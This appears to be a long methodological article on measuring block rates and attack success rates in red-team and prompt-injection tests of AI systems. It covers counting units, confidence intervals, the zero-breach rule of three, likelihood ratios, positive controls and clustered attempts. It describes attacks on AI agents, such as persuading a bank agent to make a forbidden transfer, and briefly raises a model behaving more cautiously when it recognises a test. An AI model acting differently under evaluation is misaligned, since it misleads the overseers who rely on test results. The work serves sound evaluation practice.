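# Statistical confidence for block rates in adversarial tests of AI systems

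## What a block rate measures

Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, means attacking an AI system to find out whether it will do something its operator forbids. The attackers may be hired specialists, volunteers competing for prizes, or other AI models. Testers often summarize the results as a *block rate*, the share of attempts that fail. The *attack success rate* is the share that succeed. A system that blocks 99% of attempts has an attack success rate of 1%, as long as both rates count the same kind of thing.

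Traditionally, red teams looked for weaknesses and described them. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so they didn't need to measure a rate to show that. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that researchers now routinely use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. They argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims.

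Similar-looking percentages can measure different things. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives two results for GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack other models with prompt injections (text that hides an attacker's instructions in a model's input). Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios. The later GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is also more robust by other measures, but these two numbers don't show the size of the improvement, because the first is a percentage of scenarios and the second is a percentage of attempts. A single scenario can include many attempts, since GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The two tests also used different kinds of injection.

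Testers have little official guidance on statistical confidence for block rates. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. It wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its best-practice document on evaluations. Testers therefore have to use methods from general statistics, which work only if the tester knows exactly what the test counted.

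### One attempt, from first message to verdict

An attacker might write to a bank's AI agent to persuade it to make a transfer it should not make. The agent's model may decline, which is a *refusal*, or it may issue a tool call, a structured request for other software to carry out the transfer. In some systems, a separate policy check then rejects calls that break written rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients. That rejection is a *denial*. A *judge*, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the outcome meets the test's rule for a successful attack. If it does, the attempt is a *breach*. Every other attempt counts as blocked, whatever stopped it.

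*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest of almost exactly this kind. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the policy check, so these are a vendor's figures, but they show how many attempts reached each stage. Participants made 788 attempts on the first level, where the policy permitted nearly everything. By Uchibeke's count, the model issued no transfer request in 202 of them. The other 586 reached the policy check, which allowed 581 and denied 5. In all, 588 attempts ended in a breach, including 7 from an early period before the policy check was fully in place.

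| Rate | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 588 of 788 attempts | 74.6% |
| Block rate | 200 of 788 attempts | 25.4% |
| Refusal rate, by Uchibeke's count | 202 of 788 attempts | 25.6% |
| Denial rate | 5 of 586 policy decisions | 0.9% |

Uchibeke's table gives the last of these figures, rounded to 1%, under the heading "Block". A reader who took it for the block rate of the whole system would conclude that 99% of attacks succeeded, when about three quarters did. A denial rate doesn't count attacks blocked by the model, which did nearly all of the blocking at this level.

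The refusal count also needs a small correction. Refusals and denials add up to 207, but only 200 attempts failed. The difference is the seven early breaches, which left no policy decision and so were counted among the 202 apparent refusals. The real number of refusals is closer to 195. The correction barely changes the percentages here, but it shows how easily an attempt that never reached the policy check can be miscounted as a refusal.

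### What to count

An attempt is one try by an attacker to make the system do something forbidden. The tester decides where one attempt ends and the next begins, so an attempt may be a single message or a long conversation. A session, or one continuous period of use, can include several attempts, and one attempt can trigger several policy decisions. On the hardest level of Uchibeke's contest, 879 attempts produced 1,911 decisions, an average of more than two per attempt.

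Testing with conversations instead of single messages can change a result by a large factor. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models from five companies. Cisco sent 30,090 single-message attacks and also held 1,456 conversations, which contained 6,986 messages. The attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 2.7% for single messages and 24.7% for conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate was lower in conversations, at 30.9% compared with 64.9% for single messages. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). A single-message rate therefore can't be converted into a conversation rate, and a tester who wants to know about conversations has to test them directly.

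The same data set can give different block rates, depending on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants planted instructions in emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read. Each try was a "chat". After seeing the agent's response, a participant could submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaches. The attack success rate was therefore 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission, which correspond to block rates of 96.8% and 87.2%. The organizers report the rate per chat. The rate per submission is also calculated correctly, but it leaves out the tries that participants chose not to submit, so it partly reflects how well they could tell which attacks had worked.

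The numerator depends on what counts as a successful attack. In most scenarios of this competition, an attempt counted as a breach only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, so its official breach rate was 8.5%. A bank that worries about money leaving an account, whether or not the user notices, would want the 16% figure.

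Testers can also count goals, the specific forbidden things an attacker tries to bring about. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the competition, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants found at least one successful attack for 13 of the 37 goals (35%). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a larger gap in an earlier competition, where over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. When the researchers used a selected subset of the attacks, they found that an attacker could reach close to 100% of the goals within ten queries for most models.

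Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because, in research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), it usually means the share of goals that attackers reached within the number of attempts the study allowed, not the share of attacks that worked. A tester can also count attackers and report the share who ever got through. Attackers matter even when attempts are the unit, because attempts by the same person tend to have similar results.

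### The observed rate and the target quantity

If 30 of 3,000 attempts breach a system, the observed breach rate is 1%. That figure describes those 3,000 attempts exactly, apart from any mistakes in judging or counting. But people usually commission a test to learn a *target quantity*, which is the true rate for a stated population of attackers, goals and conditions. Statisticians call this the estimand, and the observed rate is an estimate of it.

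Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, reporting those rates is a descriptive claim about the patients in the trial. Expecting a similar advantage among other patients is an inferential claim, which requires the trial's patients to be representative of those others. Calling the new treatment better is an evaluative claim, which also has to take account of matters like side effects. Similarly, in red-teaming, it is descriptive to say that attackers breached 1% of attempts, inferential to say that attackers like these would breach about 1% of further attempts, and evaluative to say that the system is safe enough to release. Statistical confidence applies to the inferential claim, and cannot establish how much harm a breach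 would do or how much harm is acceptable.

To pin down the target, the same authors specify a threat model with three parts: a success rule *s*, a distribution of goals 𝒟, and a set of conditions, which covers matters such as the attacker's resources and information. If *L* is the system and *P* a harmful request drawn from 𝒟, the simplest target is the probability that one plain request succeeds:

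α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ]

The matching target block rate is 1 − α. A real test doesn't have access to the rule *s* or the distribution 𝒟, so it uses a judge and a finite list of requests instead, and either substitute may be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier evaluation had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that complying would clearly break the rules for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would not break them for two. The earlier evaluation had reported success rates above 80% in this category. Running the same ten requests thousands of times would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but would not have corrected this error.

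Test conditions matter just as much when the attackers are people. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. The organizers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as measures of security in deployment. The warning seems right, but the upper bound is harder to accept because it would hold only against attackers no more capable than the 464 who took part.

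NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider set need a larger margin of uncertainty because the benchmark includes only some of those questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set.

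The same reasoning applies to attackers. A claim about how the tested attackers would do if they continued is narrower than a claim about new attackers from the same population, which must also account for variation between attackers. A claim about a different population, such as criminal groups with months to prepare, goes beyond both. If the test included no attackers of that kind, no formula can estimate the block rate against them from its results.

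### What a 95% confidence interval says

Suppose a test gives a block rate of 92% with a 95% confidence interval from 90% to 94%. The 95% describes the method that produced the interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, defines an X% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals have, in repeated sampling, an X% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. If we repeated the whole test many times with fresh attackers from the same population and computed a new interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true block rate. The range from 90% to 94% is one such interval, and it either contains the true rate or does not.

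*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists as a common error the claim that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying within the computed interval, here 90% to 94%. Such a claim requires a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, and the resulting range is a Bayesian credible interval, not a confidence interval. The confidence interval also doesn't predict that 95% of future tests will give a rate between 90% and 94%. Even under ideal conditions, with two independent studies of equal precision, the first study's 95% interval has about an 83% chance of containing the second study's estimate, because both estimates vary.

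These errors are common among people who use intervals in their work. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognized all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticized the questionnaire's wording, so the 2% may be too low, but about a dozen studies found that people struggle with intervals.

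The interval is more usefully read as the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Greenland and colleagues stress that condition. The usual assumptions include that the study's observations were randomly selected and that nobody chose which results to publish based on how they came out. The first assumption is doubtful in red-team contests, because participants volunteer. A confidence interval measures only sampling variation, under a model of how the sampling worked, so it doesn't account for a judge who misses breaches or a list of goals that leaves out the important ones.

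### An invented test

The following data set is invented. Sixty attackers make 50 attempts each, 3,000 in all, and 30 attempts end in a breach. The block rate is 2,970 / 3,000 = 99.0%. This pooled figure is the test's *headline rate*. The breaches are distributed as follows.

| Attackers | Attempts | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 50 | 12 |
| Attacker B | 50 | 8 |
| Attacker C | 50 | 4 |
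| Attacker D | 50 | 3 |
| Attacker E | 50 | 2 |
| Attacker F | 50 | 1 |
| The other 54 attackers | 2,700 | 0 |
| All 60 attackers | 3,000 | 30 |

If we count attackers instead of attempts, the block rate is 90%, because 54 of the 60 attackers never got through. Both percentages are correct, but a buyer who reads only "99% of 3,000 attacks blocked" can't tell how precise the 99% is, since the attempts came from just 60 attackers. The buyer also can't tell which attackers the rate applies to, since most never succeeded and one succeeded 12 times, or how many tries it covers, since an attacker who fails may be able to try again.

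## Confidence intervals for independent attempts, and what zero breaches show

The easiest test to analyze is one in which every attempt has the same probability *p* of ending in a breach, and the outcome of one attempt gives no information about the outcome of another. The number of breaches *X* in *n* attempts then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

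Pr(*X* = *x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

The invented test breaks these conditions, since six of its 60 attackers produced all the breaches. The intervals in this section are therefore too narrow for it, and the next section widens them. They are still a useful starting point because they show how precise the estimate would be if the 3,000 attempts were independent.

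### Four ways to compute the interval

The formulas below give an interval for the breach rate. Subtracting both ends from 100% gives the interval for the block rate. The observed breach rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

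*p̂* ± *z* × √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*]

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For 30 breaches in 3,000 attempts it is 0.18 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.64% to 1.36%.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal curve, but it computes the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed rate. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within *z* standard errors of *p*. Solving that condition, which is a quadratic equation in *p*, gives:

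[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

For the invented test, this gives (31.92 ± 10.85) / 3,003.84, or a breach rate between 0.70% and 1.42% and a block rate between 98.58% and 99.30%. The center of the breach-rate interval is 1.06%, slightly above the observed 1%, because the formula in effect adds about two breaches and two blocked attempts to the data.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 30 or more breaches would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 30 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. The interval therefore covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is.

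A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible before the test. The prior is usually a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), because it keeps the calculation simple. After *x* breaches in *n* attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), and the range between its 2.5% and 97.5% points is a 95% credible interval. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible beforehand. With this prior, the updated distribution for the invented test is Beta(31, 2971).

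| Method | 30 breaches in 3,000 | 0 breaches in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.64% to 1.36% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.70% to 1.42% | 0% to 0.13% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.68% to 1.42% | 0% to 0.12% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.70% to 1.42% | 0.001% to 0.12% |

The choice of method hardly matters when there are 30 breaches. But if all 3,000 attacks fail, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true breach rate is certain to be zero.

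### Why the normal approximation fails near 0% and 100%

The zero-width interval is an extreme case of a more general fault. The method estimates the margin of error from the observed rate, so when a test happens to produce too few breaches, the margin is also too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows real cases from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some intervals have zero width and others extend past 0% or 100%.

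Bowyer and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and computed intervals by several methods. At 100 data points, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. It can't help when a test finds no breaches, because resampling 3,000 blocked attempts produces only blocked attempts. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and the paper recommends either one.

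Block rates are a harder case than this simulation suggests. It draws rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so only about 2% of them lie within one percentage point of either end, while testers hope for block rates very close to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples. That is reasonable for a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, but the approximation can fail badly when the event is rare.

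*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the coverage of the standard (Wald) 95% interval can fall well below 95%. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because one event in 591 trials gives an interval that reaches just above 0.5%, while one event in 592 gives an interval that stops just below it. About 15% of samples contain exactly one event, and their intervals all miss the true rate once the sample reaches 592.

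The same thing happens with as many attempts as in the invented test. If the true breach rate were 1%, the normal interval from 3,000 independent attempts would contain it about 93% of the time. If the true rate were 0.1%, coverage would fall to about 80%, and in nearly all the misses the whole interval would lie below the true rate, making the system look safer than it is. Coverage depends more on the expected number of breaches, here 30 or 3, than on the number of attempts.

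The Wilson interval would cover those two rates about 95% and 97% of the time. But Brown and colleagues show that its coverage drops to 83.8% at a still lower true rate of about 0.18/*n*, or 0.006% for 3,000 attempts. At that rate, the interval misses when a test happens to record a breach, because it then lies above the true rate. For a tester who wants to avoid overstating safety, this error is more acceptable than the normal approximation's.

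Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval wastefully conservative because its coverage can be well above 95%. This is a minor fault for a safety claim, and at 30 breaches in 3,000 attempts the interval is only about 0.02 percentage points wider than the Wilson interval. A tester can reasonably report the Wilson interval when there are some breaches, and the Clopper-Pearson interval when there are none or when someone needs guaranteed coverage.

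### Zero breaches

A test with no breaches has an exact upper bound that takes one line to derive. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so for large *n* this upper limit is very close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the approximation in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and it became known as the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000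 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

With no breaches in 3,000 attempts, the exact upper bound on the breach rate is 0.0998%, and the rule-of-three approximation is 0.1%. This supports a block rate of at least 99.9%, with 95% confidence. The table above gives 0.12% for the same data because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% there. Both methods are valid, but a report should state which one it uses.

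Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* by saying that after no events among *n* patients, three events among another *n* would be quite possible. If a system's true breach rate were at the upper bound of 0.1%, another 3,000 attempts would produce three breaches on average.

Testers can use the same formula before a test to choose its size. If a system's true breach rate is *p*, a rate its operator would consider too high, the chance of a false all-clear, with no breaches in *n* attempts, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 attempts if the true rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. A BMJ (2017) blog post gives the equivalent figure for drug trials, where detecting a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 takes 3,000 subjects. A test of 3,000 attempts would produce no breaches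 74% of the time if the true rate were 0.01%, and 97% of the time if it were 0.001%.

The upper bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Multiplying 0.1% by a million future attempts gives a forecast of 1,000 breaches, while a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives an average rate of 1/3,002, or about 333 breaches. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, sets *a* and *b* to one half and gives about 167. Statisticians describe both priors as noninformative, but the 95% upper bound is 0.10% under the uniform prior and 0.064% under the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes these points about upper bounds and priors, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. It recommends putting whatever is really known into the prior and using the full distribution that results. The choice between these two priors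 would barely matter with 30 breaches, but zero breaches provide so little information that the result depends heavily on the prior.

Cautious bounds also become too pessimistic when they are averaged. Suppose the 3,000 clean attempts covered ten goals, with 300 attempts for each. The rule of three bounds the breach rate for each goal at about 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also about 1%. Applied to all 3,000 attempts together, the rule bounds the average rate at 0.1%. Averaging the separate bounds gives a figure ten times higher because it amounts to assuming that all ten goals are at their worst plausible rate at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for compounding pessimism in this way. It adds that people who apply the rule only where they saw no events end up comparing a worst case for one option with an ordinary estimate for another.

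### How far a clean record should change someone's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs addresses how much more confident a decision-maker should be after a test in which no attack succeeded. An upper bound doesn't answer that question. Kaur builds on Hanley and Lippman-Hand's result and claims no new mathematics.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system. Under one, its breach rate is elevated, at some rate *p*. Under the other it is acceptable, at a fraction *r* of that rate. Kaur usually sets *r* to one half, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

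Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

The odds after the test that the rate is elevated equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio Λ₀. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the elevated rate.

Suppose a system's breach rate is either an elevated 0.1% or an acceptable 0.05%. The probability of zero breaches in 3,000 independent attempts is 5.0% at the elevated rate and 22.3% at the acceptable one, a ratio of 0.22. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the elevated rate at 18%. This is weaker evidence against the elevated rate than the 5.0% alone might suggest, because a system with the acceptable rate would usually have been breached too. If the two rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the ratio is 0.86 and the chance of the elevated rate falls only from 50% to 46%, so 3,000 failed attacks barely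 help to distinguish them.

Kaur uses these formulas to make a table of the claims that zero breaches can support. The columns give the elevated rate, and the entries give the number of independent attempts needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
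| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of a false all-clear below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 3,000 attempts and no breaches, a tester can make every claim in the 1% column. In the 0.1% column, the test is large enough to halve the odds and just large enough to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%. For the two lowest rates, the tester can report only the upper bound of 0.1%, which is well above those rates. Detecting a difference between two systems requires different sample sizes.

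How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, the ratio can be at most 1 divided by the product of two numbers: the prior odds that the rate is elevated, and the harm of releasing an unsafe system relative to that of an unnecessary delay. If a bad release is 100 times as harmful as a delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower, which is the last row of the table. With even odds, the ratio of 0.22 from 3,000 clean attempts would justify release only if a bad release were less than about 4.5 times as harmful as a delay. The rule is useful because the tester has to state both numbers to apply it, though people may disagree widely about them.

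Kaur argues that larger tests are the wrong remedy when breaches are very rare. If 100,000 independent attempts are the most anyone can afford, zero breaches can't halve the odds of an elevated rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%, so the case for safety has to rest on other kinds of evidence. The 100,000 limit is an assumption about budgets, and cheaper automated attacks would raise it. One competition described earlier drew 1.8 million attempts, although they were spread over several models and far from independent. But each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many attempts, so some rates would still be too low to test with a larger budget.

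A tester can get around the limit by counting a more common event. Kaur's result holds for a fixed success rule, and a stricter judge that also flags borderline outcomes raises the measured rate. In the bank example, a tester could count every forbidden transfer request the model makes, including those the policy check denies. Every breach requires such a request, so an upper bound on the request rate is also an upper bound on the breach rate, and the tester can estimate the request rate from the requests that occur.

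### When one breach outweighs a clean record

The likelihood ratio for a single breach is close to Λ₀/*r*, so when *r* is one half, it is about twice the ratio for a clean record. The following figures, calculated with Kaur's formulas for 3,000 attempts, are the factors by which each result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | No breaches | One breach |
|---|---|---|
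| 1% and 0.5% | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.99 | 1.97 |

One breach shifts the odds more than a clean record in the two lower rows, but less in the upper rows. Kaur calculates that the two shift the odds equally when the elevated rate is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.023% for 3,000 attempts. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against frequent breaches but weak evidence against rare ones.

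In the second row, one breach in 3,000 attempts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.45, so it counts in the system's favor. This is because a breach rate of 0.1% would produce about three breaches on average, and one is closer to the 1.5 expected at 0.05%. However, the conclusion depends on there being only two possible rates. Suppose the system might also have a rate of 0.001%. The probability of exactly one breach is about 15% at 0.1%, 33% at 0.05% and 3% at 0.001%. The breach still favors 0.05% over 0.1%, but it also favors 0.1% over 0.001% by a factor of about five, so someone who had hoped for the lowest rate should be more worried after the breach.

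The strength of a clean record depends on the chosen hypotheses in the same way. For 3,000 clean attempts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.74 if the acceptable rate is 0.09%, 0.22 if it is 0.05%, and 0.05 if it is zero. The sample sizes in Kaur's table also depend on the acceptable rate, except in the rows for the upper bound and the false all-clear. A tester who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to name both rates and should choose them before seeing the results. A Bayesian analysis considers all possible rates instead of just two, but it needs a prior, which still has a lot of influence on the result after a clean record.

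Whether an attack can succeed at all is a different question from how often attacks succeed. One genuine breach settles the first question, and no number of failed attempts is as conclusive. Kaur uses ε for the chance that a reported breach is a false alarm. A breach that the testers have reproduced multiplies the odds that the system is breachable by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. A clean record barely changes those odds when successful attacks are rare. Kaur warns against comparing these two ratios to make benchmarks look worthless, because one concerns whether a breach is possible and the other concerns its rate.

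### Why a clean record needs a positive control

The calculations so far don't account for the attackers' skill. Three thousand failures by people who couldn't have breached any system are not evidence of safety, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish them from 3,000 failures by experts.

Kaur handles this by replacing the two breach rates with two success rates for the whole attack procedure. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the procedure succeeds against a system with elevated risk, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent runs without a success, the likelihood ratio is:

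Λ₀ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

If a team of attackers would breach 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 fixed prompts where the elevated rate is 0.1% per prompt. Skilled attackers can therefore provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. But if the team would breach 90% of both kinds of system, the ratio is 1, and a failed campaign doesn't indicate which kind the team faced. A high success rate against unsafe systems is useful as evidence only if the rate against acceptable systems is lower. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

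To estimate *q*₁, a tester needs a *positive control*, a system already known to be breakable, which the same attackers try to breach using the same procedure and conditions. Their failure against the target is informative if they usually succeed against the control, but may only show that they were weak if they fail there too. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rates against them. The first level of Uchibeke's contest could serve as a rough control for the later ones, since most attempts there succeeded, showing that participants could get the model to request a forbidden transfer.

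The breach rate measured on a control has its own sampling error. Suppose attackers breach the control in 18 of 20 independent campaigns. The estimate of *q*₁ is 90%, but its Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. If *q*₀ is 10% and the true value of *q*₁ is 70%, the ratio for one failed campaign against the target is 0.33 instead of 0.11.

The choice of control matters even more. A system with no defenses would give a *q*₁ near 100%, but the tester usually wants to rule out a serious weakness in a defended system, so the control should be about as hard to breach as a system of that kind. Kaur acknowledges that treating the control as a valid stand-in is an assumption, and that *q*₀ is even harder to estimate because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. A tester who cannot measure *q*₀ can assume a high value, which makes the clean record weaker evidence.

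### What counts as an independent trial

All of these results require independent trials. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. A second trial requires a different attacker who starts from the beginning and shares no information with the first. By this standard, the invented test has at most 60 trials if its attackers adapted as they went. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favor by counting adaptive messages as separate trials.

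If attempts are independent but some goals are easier to reach than others, the zero-breach bound still holds for the average breach rate across the attempts made, because this variation makes zero breaches slightly less likely than if the same rate applied to every attempt. But if attempts are correlated, so that they tend to fail together, zero breaches are more likely than the formula assumes, and the true upper bound is higher than 3/*n*.

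Correlation is most serious when it affects every attempt at once. A model that recognizes a test might behave more cautiously throughout it, and the results of all 3,000 attempts would then depend on that recognition. More attempts of the same kind would measure the model's behavior under test more precisely without showing how it behaves in use. A positive control doesn't fix this if the control behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, because *q*₁ will then overstate how well the attackers can expose the target. Kaur argues that this kind of shared dependence limits the information that any combination of test results can provide, but doesn't settle how adaptive attacks perform when breaches are very rare. Correlation within groups of attempts is easier to handle, because a tester who records which attacker made each attempt can estimate it from the results.

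## Correcting for attempts that are not independent

The intervals in the previous section assume that the 3,000 attempts are independent. Real attempts usually come in *clusters*, groups with related outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. In the invented test, one of the 60 attackers produced 12 of the 30 breaches. Another 60 attackers from the same population might include nobody as successful, or several who are, so a repeat of the test could easily give half or twice the observed breach rate of 1%.

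### Where the dependence comes from

Successive attempts by one attacker are the most obvious cluster, because attackers differ in skill and tend to repeat an approach that works. If attackers share tips, their results are correlated too, and the whole team is one cluster.

Automated tools create clusters by rewording the same attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful prompt injections on only 385 of the tasks, an average of about 19 per task. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 on 187 tasks, or about 23 per task. A language model then sorted the successful attacks by strategy and rated how well those strategies explained a set of attacks that the tools had not produced. For both tools, the ratings stopped improving early in the run, which suggests that later successes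 mostly reused the same few strategies.

A second result supports this. The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked it with new methods. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the test is small, nobody has checked the ratings against human judgment, and the researchers don't attribute the result to narrow coverage alone. They also don't report the number of distinct strategies, so readers can't work out how many independent attacks the 7,132 represent. But a tester who used such a tool to measure a block rate could not count every rewording as new evidence.

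In the competition with 271,588 chats, the organizers removed exact duplicates, but this leaves reworded attacks in the data. Removing those as well would change the quantity being estimated, because real attackers also reuse attacks that work. It is usually better to keep every attempt, record which strategy or template it used, and treat attempts that share a strategy as a cluster.

Attempts can also share a scenario or a prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the exact 95% interval for this rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts drew problematic responses in about half of its samples, so responses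 to the same prompt were clearly related. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses, and treating the 1,640 responses as independent would make the estimate look too precise.

### The design effect

The precision lost to clustering can be calculated from the variance of a sum. Suppose *n* attempts come in clusters of *m*, and each attempt is scored 1 if it ends in a breach and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Two scores from the same cluster have covariance *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the *intraclass correlation*. This correlation is 0 if outcomes within a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) equivalently defines *ρ* as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

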